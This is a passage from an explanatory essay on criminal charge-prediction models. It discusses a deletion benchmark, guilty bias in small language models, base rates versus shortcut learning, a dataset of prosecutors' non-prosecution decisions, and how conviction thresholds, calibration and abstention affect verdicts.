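Wang and colleagues answered several of these objections in November 2026 with a benchmark called CAIL-MC. The larger part consists of matched pairs, in which the second version of a case changes a decisive fact, such as making the defendant too young. These are mostly cases of denial, so the expected answer is relatively clear. The other part deals with missing evidence and uses cases from two Chinese collections: LeCaRD, which other researchers built for legal case retrieval, and Criminal-S, from the 2018 work that introduced the FewShot model.

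For each case, Wang and colleagues prepared four texts. The purse case could look like this:

| Condition | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All five sentences | Established |
| Partial but sufficient | Chen, who is 34, boarded a bus. When Lin looked away, Chen slipped a purse out of Lin's bag and hid it inside a coat. The purse held 6,000 yuan. | Established |
| Partial and insufficient | Chen, who is 34, boarded the number 12 bus on a rainy morning. Lin was in the next seat with an open handbag. Chen got off at the next stop with Lin's purse, which held 6,000 yuan. | Not established |
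| Accusation only | The defendant is accused of being involved in theft. | Not established |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced the shortened versions under detailed rules. For the sufficient version, it could remove only background, repetition and other inessential information. It had to record each deleted passage and explain why the remaining facts were still enough. A fact did not have to appear word for word if a reader could reasonably infer it.

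For the insufficient version, GPT-5.6 Sol had to remove the support for at least one necessary condition and leave no facts that implied it. In the purse case, deleting the sentence about the debt would not be enough, because the secret taking would still reveal Chen's intent. The model was not allowed to add an innocent explanation or state that a missing fact was untrue. These rules separate an unsupported element from one that is denied or can still be inferred.

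Under the instructions, the two partial versions should also be similar in length, lose similar amounts of text, read equally fluently, and keep the original order and style. The legal requirements took priority over these aims, so individual pairs could still differ in length. The sufficient version is the closest the benchmark comes to deleting irrelevant text. A model that answered "not guilty" whenever a description was short would do well on the insufficient version but fail on the sufficient one.

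After an automated check, two reviewers with training in criminal law examined each source case with its variants and decided whether to keep the set. They agreed on 65 of the 80 LeCaRD cases and 194 of the 200 Criminal-S cases, and a senior expert settled the other 21. Wang and colleagues discarded 10 LeCaRD cases, leaving 70 from LeCaRD and 200 from Criminal-S, each with four texts. The lower agreement on LeCaRD suggests that deciding whether the remaining evidence is sufficient can be difficult even for lawyers. Because the reviewers could compare every variant with the original, their agreement doesn't show what they would have decided from the shortened text alone.

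Wang and colleagues apply "not established" only to the named charge and the supplied facts. The label does not mean that the defendant is innocent in fact or of every other offence. The benchmark also does not test whether evidence is credible or meets a court's standard of proof. All the texts begin as descriptions of real cases, so the objection about silence in a summary still applies unless one accepts the rule that only the supplied facts count.

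### Results for two unmodified models

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, two open models that are small by the standards of 2026. They used the base versions and made no changes to correct guilty bias. They measured the false guilty rate (FGR) on the insufficient and accusation-only texts and the false not-guilty rate (FNR) on the full and sufficient ones.

| Model | Cases | FGR | FNR |
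|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LeCaRD | 85.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Criminal-S | 63.0% | 3.25% |
| GLM-4-9B | LeCaRD | about 81% | 3.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Criminal-S | 84.25% | 0.25% |

The figure of about 81% is calculated from GLM-4-9B's other scores on the same cases. Both models accepted nearly every charge that the facts supported, but also most charges that the facts did not support. On Criminal-S, for example, GLM-4-9B found the charge established in 337 of the 400 texts that did not support it and missed only one of the 400 that did.

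A model that always answered "established" would have an FNR of zero, so the low FNR does not show that the models assessed the evidence well. For the same reason, the length control reveals little about models that convict in nearly every condition. It is more useful when a model acquits more often, because it can help show whether the model is responding to the missing evidence or just to a shorter text.

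The FGR combines bare accusations with insufficient descriptions, which are longer but lack an element, and a model could do badly on the first and still do well on the second. The totals limit how much of the error the bare accusations can explain. Qwen3-8B convicted on 119 of the 140 unsupported LeCaRD texts, and only 70 of those 140 were bare accusations. Even if it convicted on all 70, it must also have convicted on at least 49 of the 70 insufficient descriptions, or 70%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 68.5% for GLM-4-9B on Criminal-S. For Qwen3-8B on Criminal-S the minimum is only 26%, so there the bare accusations could account for most of the errors.

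The sample is small, especially for LeCaRD, where the 95% margin of error on Qwen3-8B's FGR is about 6.6 percentage points. An error of that size would not change the overall result.

Wang and colleagues also rewrote 1,150 cases from CAIL, the collection used in the 2022 test, at three levels of evidence. Qwen3-8B found the charge established in 97.7% of the texts with all the facts, 94.8% of those with some of the facts, and 93.8% of those with only the accusation. Its score favoring "established" over "not established" averaged 0.58 higher with the full facts than with the accusation alone, so the evidence affected the score but rarely changed the verdict.

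The accusation-only result avoids most of the disputes about deletion. It does not depend on sentence labels, and there is no suspicious conduct from which to infer intent. An accusation alone is not enough for a court to convict someone of theft. But every accusation used the same sentence with a different charge inserted, and another wording might have produced a different rate.

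## Whether base rates or shortcuts make models keep the charge

Base rates and shortcuts are the two main explanations for why a model keeps its charge after a deletion. Base rates are how common each answer is in the training data. Almost everyone in that data is guilty, so a model could give a missing element its proper weight and still assign guilt a much higher probability. Shortcuts are cues that correlate with the right label in the training data but don't make it right. A model that recognises robbery from a few stock phrases will keep predicting robbery as long as those phrases remain.

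The explanations call for different remedies. If models keep the charge because of base rates, adding innocent cases or raising the threshold for conviction should help. But neither change would necessarily teach a model to look for the elements if it relies on shortcuts.

### The odds of guilt in the training data

An and colleagues added about 231 innocent cases to the training data. They do not say which release of CAIL they used, but Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CAIL 2018* lists a smaller training set of 154,592 cases and a larger one of 1,710,856. Dividing each by 231 puts the starting odds of guilt at about 669 to 1 or 7,406 to 1. Even with all 462 innocent cases in the smaller training set, the odds would have been about 335 to 1.

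Suppose a description contains nothing about the defendant's mental state. Under Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, the effect depends on how much more often this gap occurs among innocent defendants than among guilty ones:

new odds of guilt = starting odds × (share of guilty cases with the gap / share of innocent cases with the gap)

If 60% of innocent cases and 3% of guilty ones had the gap, it would be 20 times as common among the innocent. That would be fairly strong evidence of innocence, but it would only lower the odds of guilt from 669 to 1 to about 33 to 1, still a 97% probability. The odds would be even only if the gap were 669 times as common among the innocent.

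That condition is very hard to meet. Even if all 231 innocent descriptions had the gap, it would hold only if at most 231 of the 154,592 convictions, or 0.15%, had the gap too. That rate would amount to about one of the 685 cases that the law students labelled. The real share is probably higher, since judges can leave undisputed facts out of their summaries. A model could therefore learn, correctly, that defendants whose intent goes unmentioned are usually convicted.

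The calculation also fits Lawformer's confidence in the original charge, which mostly stayed above 80% unless the conduct was missing. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. A gap would have to be about 167 times as common among the innocent as among the guilty to lower the odds that far from 669 to 1.

A model that keeps the charge because of base rates would predict real trial verdicts well, because the acquittal rate that Lu and colleagues report implies odds of conviction above 999 to 1, but it would still violate the presumption of innocence.

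The figure of 669 to 1 combines charges that differ widely in frequency. A classifier picks the single most probable label, so "innocent" has to be more probable than each individual charge, not than all convictions combined. Xiao and colleagues report that the ten most common charges make up 79.0% of CAIL2018 and the ten rarest only 0.12%. That averages about 211,000 cases per common charge and 321 per rare charge, which is fewer than the 462 innocent cases. If base rates explained the failures, models should predict "innocent" much more often when an element is missing from a case with a rare charge than from one with a common charge. An and colleagues did not make this comparison.

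### Shortcuts and partial-input baselines

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, which they call shortcut learning. A network learns a rule that works on its training data but is not the rule its developers intended. Developers usually take their test cases from the same source as their training cases, so the unintended rule scores well on those too.

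Researchers often look for shortcuts with a partial-input baseline, a model trained on inputs that are each missing something essential. Much of this work concerns natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or does neither. The second sentence alone should not be enough to decide this. Yet Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a model on only the second sentences of a well-known dataset, and it chose the right answer 70% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues in their choice of words, such as "sleeping", which often appeared in sentences that contradicted the first.

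A model trained on both sentences reached 91%, and Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether it relied on the same clues. They rewrote the first sentence in 300 examples so that the right answer changed while the clues in the second sentence stayed the same. In one example, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding it through the Sahara, which made the second sentence, about riding an ox in a desert, true instead of false. For five of the six kinds of change, the model gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases, but for the sixth, from "neither" to "true", it did so in only 42%. Overall, the model used the first sentence much more than the partial-input result suggests.

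A partial-input baseline can also miss a shortcut. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), researchers added a code word to each sentence in a pair, so that only the two words together revealed the answer. A baseline that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, but a model that saw both could get every answer right by matching the code words, without understanding either sentence.

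For charge prediction, a partial-input baseline would be a new model trained on descriptions with, for example, the conduct sentences removed. The deletion test, by contrast, removes sentences only from the test cases. If the baseline did well, the remaining sentences must contain clues to the charge, but models trained on complete descriptions might not depend on those clues.

### How much the facts change the odds

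If base rates were the only problem, facts would change the odds by roughly the right amount, but the verdict would stay the same because the starting odds were so extreme. A shortcut would make the model respond to legally irrelevant wording and perhaps fail to respond to facts that decide the case.

Base rates alone do not explain Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. The model leaned heavily towards guilt from the start, as the base-rate explanation requires, but it also gave the facts too little weight. Compared with a bare accusation, the full facts raised its average score for "established" by only 0.58. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the full facts typically multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (e^0.58). A complete account of a theft should be far stronger evidence than an accusation.

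### A knife and a baton

An and colleagues studied the effect of wording in an experiment that changed facts instead of deleting them. They took pairs of charges that differ in one element and edited descriptions of one charge to meet the definition of the other. They wrote a common and an uncommon version of each change, such as adding a knife or a baton, and used 200 cases for each pair of charges. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model wrongly kept the old charge, with the common version first in each pair of figures.

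| Model | Knife | Baton | Switchblade | Pepper spray | Road closed | Sewer repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.5 | 88.0 | 26.0 | 88.0 | 79.5 | 96.0 |
| Lawformer | 48.0 | 84.0 | 33.5 | 59.5 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| TopJudge | 45.5 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 63.5 | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| BiLSTM | 83.0 | 82.5 | 47.0 | 77.5 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| FewShot | 91.0 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |

The baton and knife turn forcible seizure into robbery. In the next pair, a thief attacks security guards with pepper spray or pursuers with a switchblade, which turns theft into robbery. In the last pair, a fatal accident happens on a road closed to the public, which turns a traffic offence into negligent homicide.

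BERT kept the old charge in 14.5% of cases after "armed with a knife" but in 88.0% after "armed with a baton". Base rates cannot explain this difference, because the cases and the competing charges were the same. BERT had apparently learned to associate knives, but not weapons in general, with robbery. Lawyers' possible hesitation to treat a baton like a knife could hardly account for a gap of 73.5 percentage points.

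Not every model showed this pattern. FewShot kept the old charge in more than 90% of cases with either weapon, so the legal point seems not to have affected its predictions at all. Most models also barely distinguished between the two versions of the closed road. As in the deletion test, when models changed the charge, the new one was not always right.

Adding one phrase about a knife changed BERT's charge in 85.5% of the forcible seizure cases, while deleting every conduct sentence changed it in only 29.6% of cases across the seven charges in the deletion test. Base rates may explain part of the difference, since robbery is a much more common label than "innocent" and a model needs less evidence to switch to it. The weapon experiment is good evidence that BERT uses a shortcut to distinguish forcible seizure from robbery, but it does not prove that a shortcut stops BERT from acquitting.

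### What charge training does to the elements

In another experiment, An and colleagues tested whether the models could identify which element a sentence concerned. They froze each trained model so that it could not learn further, then collected the numbers it used to represent each sentence. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the law students' element labels from these numbers. If a probe does well, the numbers must contain information about the elements.

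The probes for all five models did far better than random labelling, but those for BERT and Lawformer generally did slightly worse after the models were trained on charges than before. For corruption cases, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 67.0 to 62.0. Precision, the share of predicted labels that are right, fell from 78.1 to 68.4, while recall, the share of true labels that the probe finds, fell only from 58.7 to 56.7. So the probe mainly got worse by assigning more elements to sentences that did not contain them.

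An and colleagues attribute this to phrases that the models had learned to associate with particular charges. For example, Lawformer associated "did not pay back money" with misappropriation of funds regardless of context. The phrase usually does describe the conduct for this charge, which can consist of keeping the money for more than three months without returning it before an investigation begins. But in one case, B took 140,000 yuan for personal expenses and did not repay it after being investigated. The crime was already complete by then, so the sentence about repayment did not describe any element of it.

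This suggests how a model could keep a charge after the evidence for an element is deleted. Researchers would remove the sentences about B's conduct, but the sentence about the unpaid money would stay because it has no element label. A model that associates the phrase in that sentence with misappropriation could still predict the charge. An and colleagues did not test whether this happened. The probe scores could also be lower simply because the model lost information that its new task did not require.

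### Five per cent of the words

A model may need very little of a legal text to make its prediction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied Legal-BERT, a version of BERT for legal language, in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*. The model had to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated in cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

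The researchers masked one word at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer fell. They then kept only the most important 5% of the words in each document. Legal-BERT's F1 score was still 66.7% with only these words, compared with 72.4% with the complete text. Many of the important words were punctuation marks or function words such as "the" and "of". In one case, masking a single square bracket changed the prediction from violations of six articles to no violation.

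These results are less dramatic than they look. Chen and colleagues chose the words by their effect on the correct answer, which may itself have made that answer easier to recover. The bracket was also an exception, since masking punctuation marks across the human rights test set left more than 99% of Legal-BERT's predictions unchanged.

The 5% result is more relevant to the deletion test than the bracket is. If a small part of a text is enough for most predictions, removing one to three sentences will often leave enough for the model to give the same answer.

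### Which cases enter the data, and in whose words

Both explanations can be traced to how cases enter the training data. To build CAIL2018, Xiao and colleagues started with 5,730,302 criminal documents of five kinds and kept only the judgments, because they needed cases with a verdict. Their dataset therefore leaves out the many weak cases that prosecutors dropped.

This selection produces the extreme odds and also removes the cases that could teach a model what happens when an element is missing. If almost every training case has all four elements, a model that checks for them and one that ignores them can make the same predictions, so training does little to favour the one that checks. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that several different rules can fit unbalanced legal data in general equally well, and that test cases from the same source cannot show which rule a model has learned.

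The wording of the descriptions also gives models cues. COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, a review by a research project on law and computation, notes that courts generally write their judgments after reaching a decision, so the facts as written may differ from how they looked beforehand. Jeong and Lee add that a description can follow the prosecution's account even when the court acquits. A model that responds to accusatory language could therefore convict an innocent defendant.

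The innocent cases in the 2022 experiment came from prosecutors' decisions, not from judgments. If the two differ in vocabulary or format, a model could learn to recognise innocence by the type of document. To guard against this in their own dataset, Lu and colleagues replaced both "defendant" and "non-prosecuted person" with "suspect", and removed statements that gave away the decision, such as an assurance that the evidence was sufficient. An and colleagues describe no comparable step. If their models did learn to recognise the document type, a judgment with an element deleted would still have the features they associate with a conviction.

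### Cases that prosecutors dropped

Lu and colleagues' dataset, PDP-Bench, includes many of the cases missing from court data. It contains 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors from January 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 charges. A model receives information about the suspect, the history of the proceedings, and the facts with a list of evidence. It must choose prosecution or one of three reasons for not prosecuting: insufficient evidence, no crime in law, or guilt without punishment. The insufficient-evidence cases come closest to the deletion test.

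Lu and colleagues kept the proportions in the published decisions, so most of the cases are prosecutions. The real imbalance is probably smaller, since Chinese prosecutors publish decisions not to prosecute far less often than decisions to prosecute.

They tested seven language models in early 2026. In the table, the overall score is essentially the share of correct answers, and the other columns give the F1 score for each reason not to prosecute.

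| Model | Overall | Insufficient evidence | No crime in law | Guilt without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 82.1% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9% | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.3% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.7% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

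GPT-OSS-20B recognised almost none of the insufficient-evidence cases, yet it scored higher overall than Qwen3.6-Max because most of the cases are prosecutions. Most of the other models did better on insufficient evidence than on the other two reasons not to prosecute. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.83 suggests that a language model can often recognise incomplete proof, at least when "insufficient evidence" is an available answer.

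The models may have used a shortcut here too. The procedural history includes any supplementary investigation, and a second round, as in the livestock official's case, is a sign of weak evidence. A model could predict the decision from this history without examining the evidence. The dataset's check for giveaways covered the facts section. Testing the models without the procedural history would show how much they depended on it.

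Some errors seem to come from applying the wrong standard. Lu and colleagues added legal definitions of the four decisions to the instructions and tested five models on a balanced sample of 100 cases. Four of the models got better at recognising insufficient evidence. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 0.70 to 0.66.

Lu and colleagues also changed the base rates directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 separate cases with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for choosing the right decision. In one version, insufficient-evidence cases made up 55% of the training set. Before this training, the model found 24% of the real insufficient-evidence cases in PDP-Bench, and 64% of its predictions of that class were correct. Afterwards, it found 91%, but only 8% of its predictions of that class were correct, which is roughly 1,000 wrong predictions for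 every 91 correct ones.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give the insufficient-evidence answer more often without learning to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. Some loss of precision was unavoidable, because even a model that assessed evidence well would overuse an answer much more common in training than in testing. The experiment partly supports the base-rate explanation, since the training mix had a very large effect on the model's answers. But changing the mix did not make the model reliable, and its F1 score for insufficient evidence fell from 0.34 to 0.14.

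### What an unchanged verdict reveals about shortcuts

When a model still predicts the charge after the evidence for one element is deleted, the remaining text and the charge's base rate were together enough to produce a guilty verdict. The result does not show how much each contributed, and it does not prove that the model ignored the deleted sentences when they were present.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, found that a set of cues can be nearly enough for a prediction without being necessary for it. They studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. One classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases to predict who won. A language model identified 200 of these phrases (4%), such as "claimant failed to", as likely to give away the result. The researchers then removed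 different phrases and compared the F1 scores, averaged over the possible outcomes.

| Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | Only the 200 giveaways | 56.07 |
| All | All except the giveaways | 60.85 |
| All except the giveaways | All except the giveaways | 61.62 |

The giveaways alone produced a score close to the full model's and above the roughly 51 that legal experts achieved with the same case summaries. Removing them from the test cases lowered the full model's score by only 1.4 points, because the other phrases usually led to the same answers. The list of giveaways was also imprecise. In a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time about which ones gave away the result, so other giveaways probably remained in the text.

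Descriptions of crimes contain similar overlaps, and some are legally relevant, such as the hidden purse that also shows Chen's intent. A model that still convicts when the description no longer states intent explicitly may therefore be relying on a shortcut, on base rates or on a sound inference from the remaining facts.

A model may also be reacting to the unusual form of a shortened description. To avoid this, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replace part of an input with the corresponding part of a randomly chosen example instead of deleting it. In natural language inference, this nearly always produces two unrelated sentences, so a model that uses both should change its answer to "neither entailment nor contradiction". Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on part of the input depended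 largely on the data. Even when that part contained clues to the answer, models trained on complete inputs did not always rely on them.

This method would be harder to use with criminal cases. Replacing the sentence about a robber's purpose with one from another case could produce an incoherent story or leave the robber guilty, and lawyers would have to decide the right verdict for each new description.

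A failed deletion test is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not prove that there is one. To prove it, researchers need to change a suspected cue while keeping the legally decisive facts the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes such a test for AI systems that look for the error in a record of another system's work. The researchers move a cue within the record but leave the error where it is, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. Researchers could run a similar test on the case of B's unpaid money. Whether B repaid the money after the investigation began has no bearing on the charge, so they could compare the model's predictions with and without the sentence about repayment. If the model predicted misappropriation more often with the sentence, it would be using the sentence as a shortcut.

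## Conservative prediction, calibration and abstention

Suppose that after the evidence for one element is removed, one model gives guilt a probability of 95% and another gives it 60%. If both pick the more likely verdict, both convict and fail the test. With a higher threshold for conviction, the second model would acquit, but the first might still convict. A model that could abstain might give no verdict.

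Any of these changes might seem to make a model more cautious, but they involve three different properties:

- Conservative prediction is about verdicts. The model gives the default verdict unless the evidence for the costlier one passes a high bar. In a criminal case, it acquits unless guilt is very probable.
- Calibration is about probabilities. Of the cases to which a calibrated model gives an 80% probability of guilt, about 80% turn out to be guilty.
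- Abstention is a third answer beside guilty and not guilty. The model declines to give a verdict.

### The bar for conviction

How high the bar should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability of guilt, and let a false acquittal cost 1 and a false conviction cost C. A conviction is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is C × (1 − p). An acquittal is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p. Convicting is cheaper when

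C × (1 − p) < p, or p > C / (C + 1)

With C = 10, the model should convict only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.909. If both errors count equally, the threshold is 0.5, which amounts to picking the likelier of two answers. In Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no version of charge prediction, the ten-to-one rule raises the threshold for the score s from 0 to ln 10, or about 2.3.

This derivation is standard in legal probabilism, the use of probability theory to analyse trials (surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, 2021). The law gives no number for proof beyond reasonable doubt. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (Dale, 2022) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that judges asked for one generally choose a figure between 0.75 and 0.95, which corresponds to a C between 3 and 19.

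Ten to one is also the Blackstone ratio, the principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict one innocent person. The cost rule does not produce errors in that ratio, because the mix of errors also depends on how strong the cases are. If 100 defendants each have a 95% probability of guilt, the rule convicts them all, which results in about five false convictions and no false acquittals.

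The harm done by an error could also differ between charges. A wrongful conviction for murder does more harm than one for petty theft, which would justify a higher standard of proof for murder. Officially, courts don't make this adjustment. Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the International Criminal Court applies the same standard to war crimes as a local court applies to petty theft.

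### Probabilities that match frequencies

The cost rule minimises costs only if p is accurate. If a model gives a group of defendants a 0.95 probability of guilt but only 80% of them are guilty, the ten-to-one rule will convict them when it should acquit.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define perfect calibration in terms of the model's confidence in its own answer. For every level t between 0 and 1,

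P(answer is correct | confidence = t) = t

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group. Suppose a model answers 60 cases with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right (80%), then answers 40 cases with confidence 0.7 and gets 28 right (70%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

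Calibration is measured against a particular set of cases and kind of label. If the labels are court verdicts, a calibrated model's probabilities match how often those courts convicted. A model that ignored the text and gave every defendant the overall conviction rate would be perfectly calibrated. But it would fail every deletion test, because almost all defendants in court data are convicted, so it would still predict guilt after the evidence for an element was removed.

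### Declining to answer

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow with the cost-based model of abstention, which dates from 1970. In this model, abstaining has its own penalty, d, and the classifier abstains when both verdicts have an expected penalty above d.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a symmetrical rule for two answers with equal error penalties. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, a model answers "yes" if p is above 0.8, answers "no" if p is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The model doesn't need an exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes".

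When the two kinds of error carry unequal losses, the abstention range is not centred on 0.5. Acquitting has a lower expected loss than abstaining if p < d. Convicting does if C × (1 − p) < d, which means p > 1 − d/C. With C = 10 and d = 0.3, the model therefore acquits below 0.3, convicts above 0.97 and abstains in between. The general formulas in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) give the same two limits. Most of the abstention range is above 0.5 because even a small risk of a false conviction has a higher expected loss than abstaining. If d were above 0.909, abstaining would never have the lowest expected loss.

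The meaning of d depends on what happens to the cases without a verdict. If a lawyer reads those files, d could be the cost of that review. A court has to reach a verdict, so anyone comparing the model with a court must decide how to count the model's abstentions. Counting them all as acquittals raises the probability of guilt required for conviction from 0.909 to 0.97, which is stricter than the costs of the two errors justify.

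None of the three properties implies either of the others. The table shows three invented models applied to 100 cases, and the correct verdict is guilty in 70 of them.

| Model | Probability of guilt | Verdicts | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 for every case | Convicts all 100 | Calibrated only |
| Y | 0.2 for every case | Acquits all 100 | Conservative only |
| Z | 0.85 for 60 cases and 0.5 for 40, with 70% guilty in each group | Convicts 60, abstains on 40 | Abstains only |

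X picks the more likely answer. Y underestimates the probability of guilt so badly that it never convicts. Z uses the symmetrical rule and abstains when the probability of guilt is between 0.2 and 0.8, but it convicts at 0.85, which is too low for the ten-to-one rule. Its probabilities are also wrong for both groups.

### Risk and coverage

A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a confidence score. It answers when the score is at or above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Moving the threshold produces a risk-coverage curve, which shows how many errors the model avoids by answering less often.

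Suppose a model answers ten cases. Ranked from most to least confident, its first six answers are right, the seventh is wrong, the eighth is right, and the last two are wrong.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

A perfect ranking would put all seven right answers first, so the model could reach 70% coverage without an error. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap.

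The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so better calibration may not improve it. Halving every confidence score, for example, leaves the order unchanged, so at 70% coverage the model still answers the same seven cases. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments with image classifiers, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, consistently reduced the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order.

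*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) applied selective classification to cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using five pretrained language models. Models pretrained on legal text were well calibrated, but larger models tended to be more overconfident than smaller versions of the same models. The best confidence estimates came from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each case several times with random parts of the network switched off and compares the answers.

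These curves normally count all errors equally. For criminal verdicts, they would need to give false convictions more weight, an extension that Rabanser and Papernot leave to future work.

### The purse case under each rule

In the insufficient version of the purse case, Chen leaves the bus with Lin's purse and the text doesn't show why. Suppose the defendant meant to keep the purse in 60% of the cases that read exactly like this one. Guilt requires intent, so a model calibrated on this group can give guilt a probability of at most 0.6. If the other elements are certain, the probability is exactly 0.6.

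| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label | 0.6 > 0.5 | Guilty |
| Ten to one | 0.6 < 0.909 | Not guilty |
| Three-way, with abstention at 0.3 | 0.3 < 0.6 < 0.97 | No verdict |

With C = 10, the expected loss is 4 for convicting, 0.6 for acquitting and 0.3 for abstaining. The same calibrated probability leads to three different answers under different decision rules, so a model can fail the deletion test even when its probability is accurate. Its developers may have chosen a rule that treats the two errors as equally bad.

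The 60% is the probability that Chen is a thief. Whether the description establishes theft is a separate question, and the answer is almost certainly no, because nothing in it proves intent. A model calibrated to Wang and colleagues' labels, which record whether the supplied facts establish the charge, should give this text a probability near zero, and all three rules would then acquit. Much of the dispute about the right threshold comes from training models on one of these questions and testing them on the other.

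### A model that is still 95% sure

If a model assigns guilt a probability of 0.95 after a deletion, it convicts even under the ten-to-one rule. C would have to be above 19 to change the verdict. Raising C that far might not help much, because the higher threshold also applies to complete descriptions. If the model assigns those 0.96, only a threshold between 0.95 and 0.96 would separate them from the shortened ones. Qwen3-8B had a similar problem, since its score barely distinguished the full facts from a bare accusation.

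The 0.95 may even be accurate as a frequency. Philosophers of law discuss a thought experiment in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and one takes no part. A prisoner picked at random is guilty with probability 0.99, which is above the bar of 0.909, yet most people think a court should not convict on that number alone. A classifier that convicts Chen because most people who leave a bus with someone else's purse are thieves also relies on a frequency alone. Some legal probabilists reply that such thin evidence should lower the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a difficulty with this reply: the evidence in the prison yard is thin because of how the example is built, not because anyone failed to collect more.

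Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, show mathematically why a calibrated model can still fail to adjust its confidence correctly when the evidence changes. They study language models that must decide whether they have enough evidence to answer a question, and compare each model's confidence with its true chance of answering correctly. Their standard, evidence-state calibration, requires the confidence to match that chance on average and to change by the same amount as the chance when the evidence changes.

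Their proof splits a model's squared error into two parts: the error in its average confidence for each problem, and the error from failing to adjust its confidence when the evidence within a problem changes. Ordinary calibration places no limit on the second part.

The same algebra applies to a deletion test, where the target is 1 for a complete description that establishes the charge and 0 for a shortened version that does not. A model that gives both versions 0.5 has the right average, so the first part of its error is zero. It is also calibrated, since half of the texts to which it gives 0.5 establish the charge. But its confidence did not change when the target fell by 1, so the second part of its error is 0.25, which is all of its squared error.

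Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, measured how confidence changes as evidence disappears. GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, answered questions about short passages while van Buuren cut away more and more of each passage. The model answered each question ten times, and van Buuren used the share of the most common answer as its confidence. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy without any passage was 5%, but confidence was still 0.52. Only the confidence figure is informative, because van Buuren chose these questions partly because accuracy on them fell.

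Entropy, which measures how widely the ten answers are spread, followed the loss of evidence more closely than confidence did. That advantage would disappear in a choice between guilty and not guilty, because entropy and confidence carry the same information when there are only two possible answers. Entropy also fails when a model is consistently wrong. When the model was asked what AFC stood for and wasn't given the passage about American football, it kept answering with versions of "Asian Football Confederation". It was consistently wrong in this way on 41 of the 400 questions in the full sample.

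*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar result for video. Reducing the frames from 18 to 6 changed the model's confidence by less than 6%, and the error rate among the questions it answered stayed about the same. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since six frames may often be enough to answer a question.

### When "no" is the risky answer

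A model that acquits everyone is extremely conservative. It passes every deletion test but fails on complete descriptions. Under the cost rule, acquitting everyone makes sense only if a false conviction is so harmful that no evidence in the data would justify the risk.

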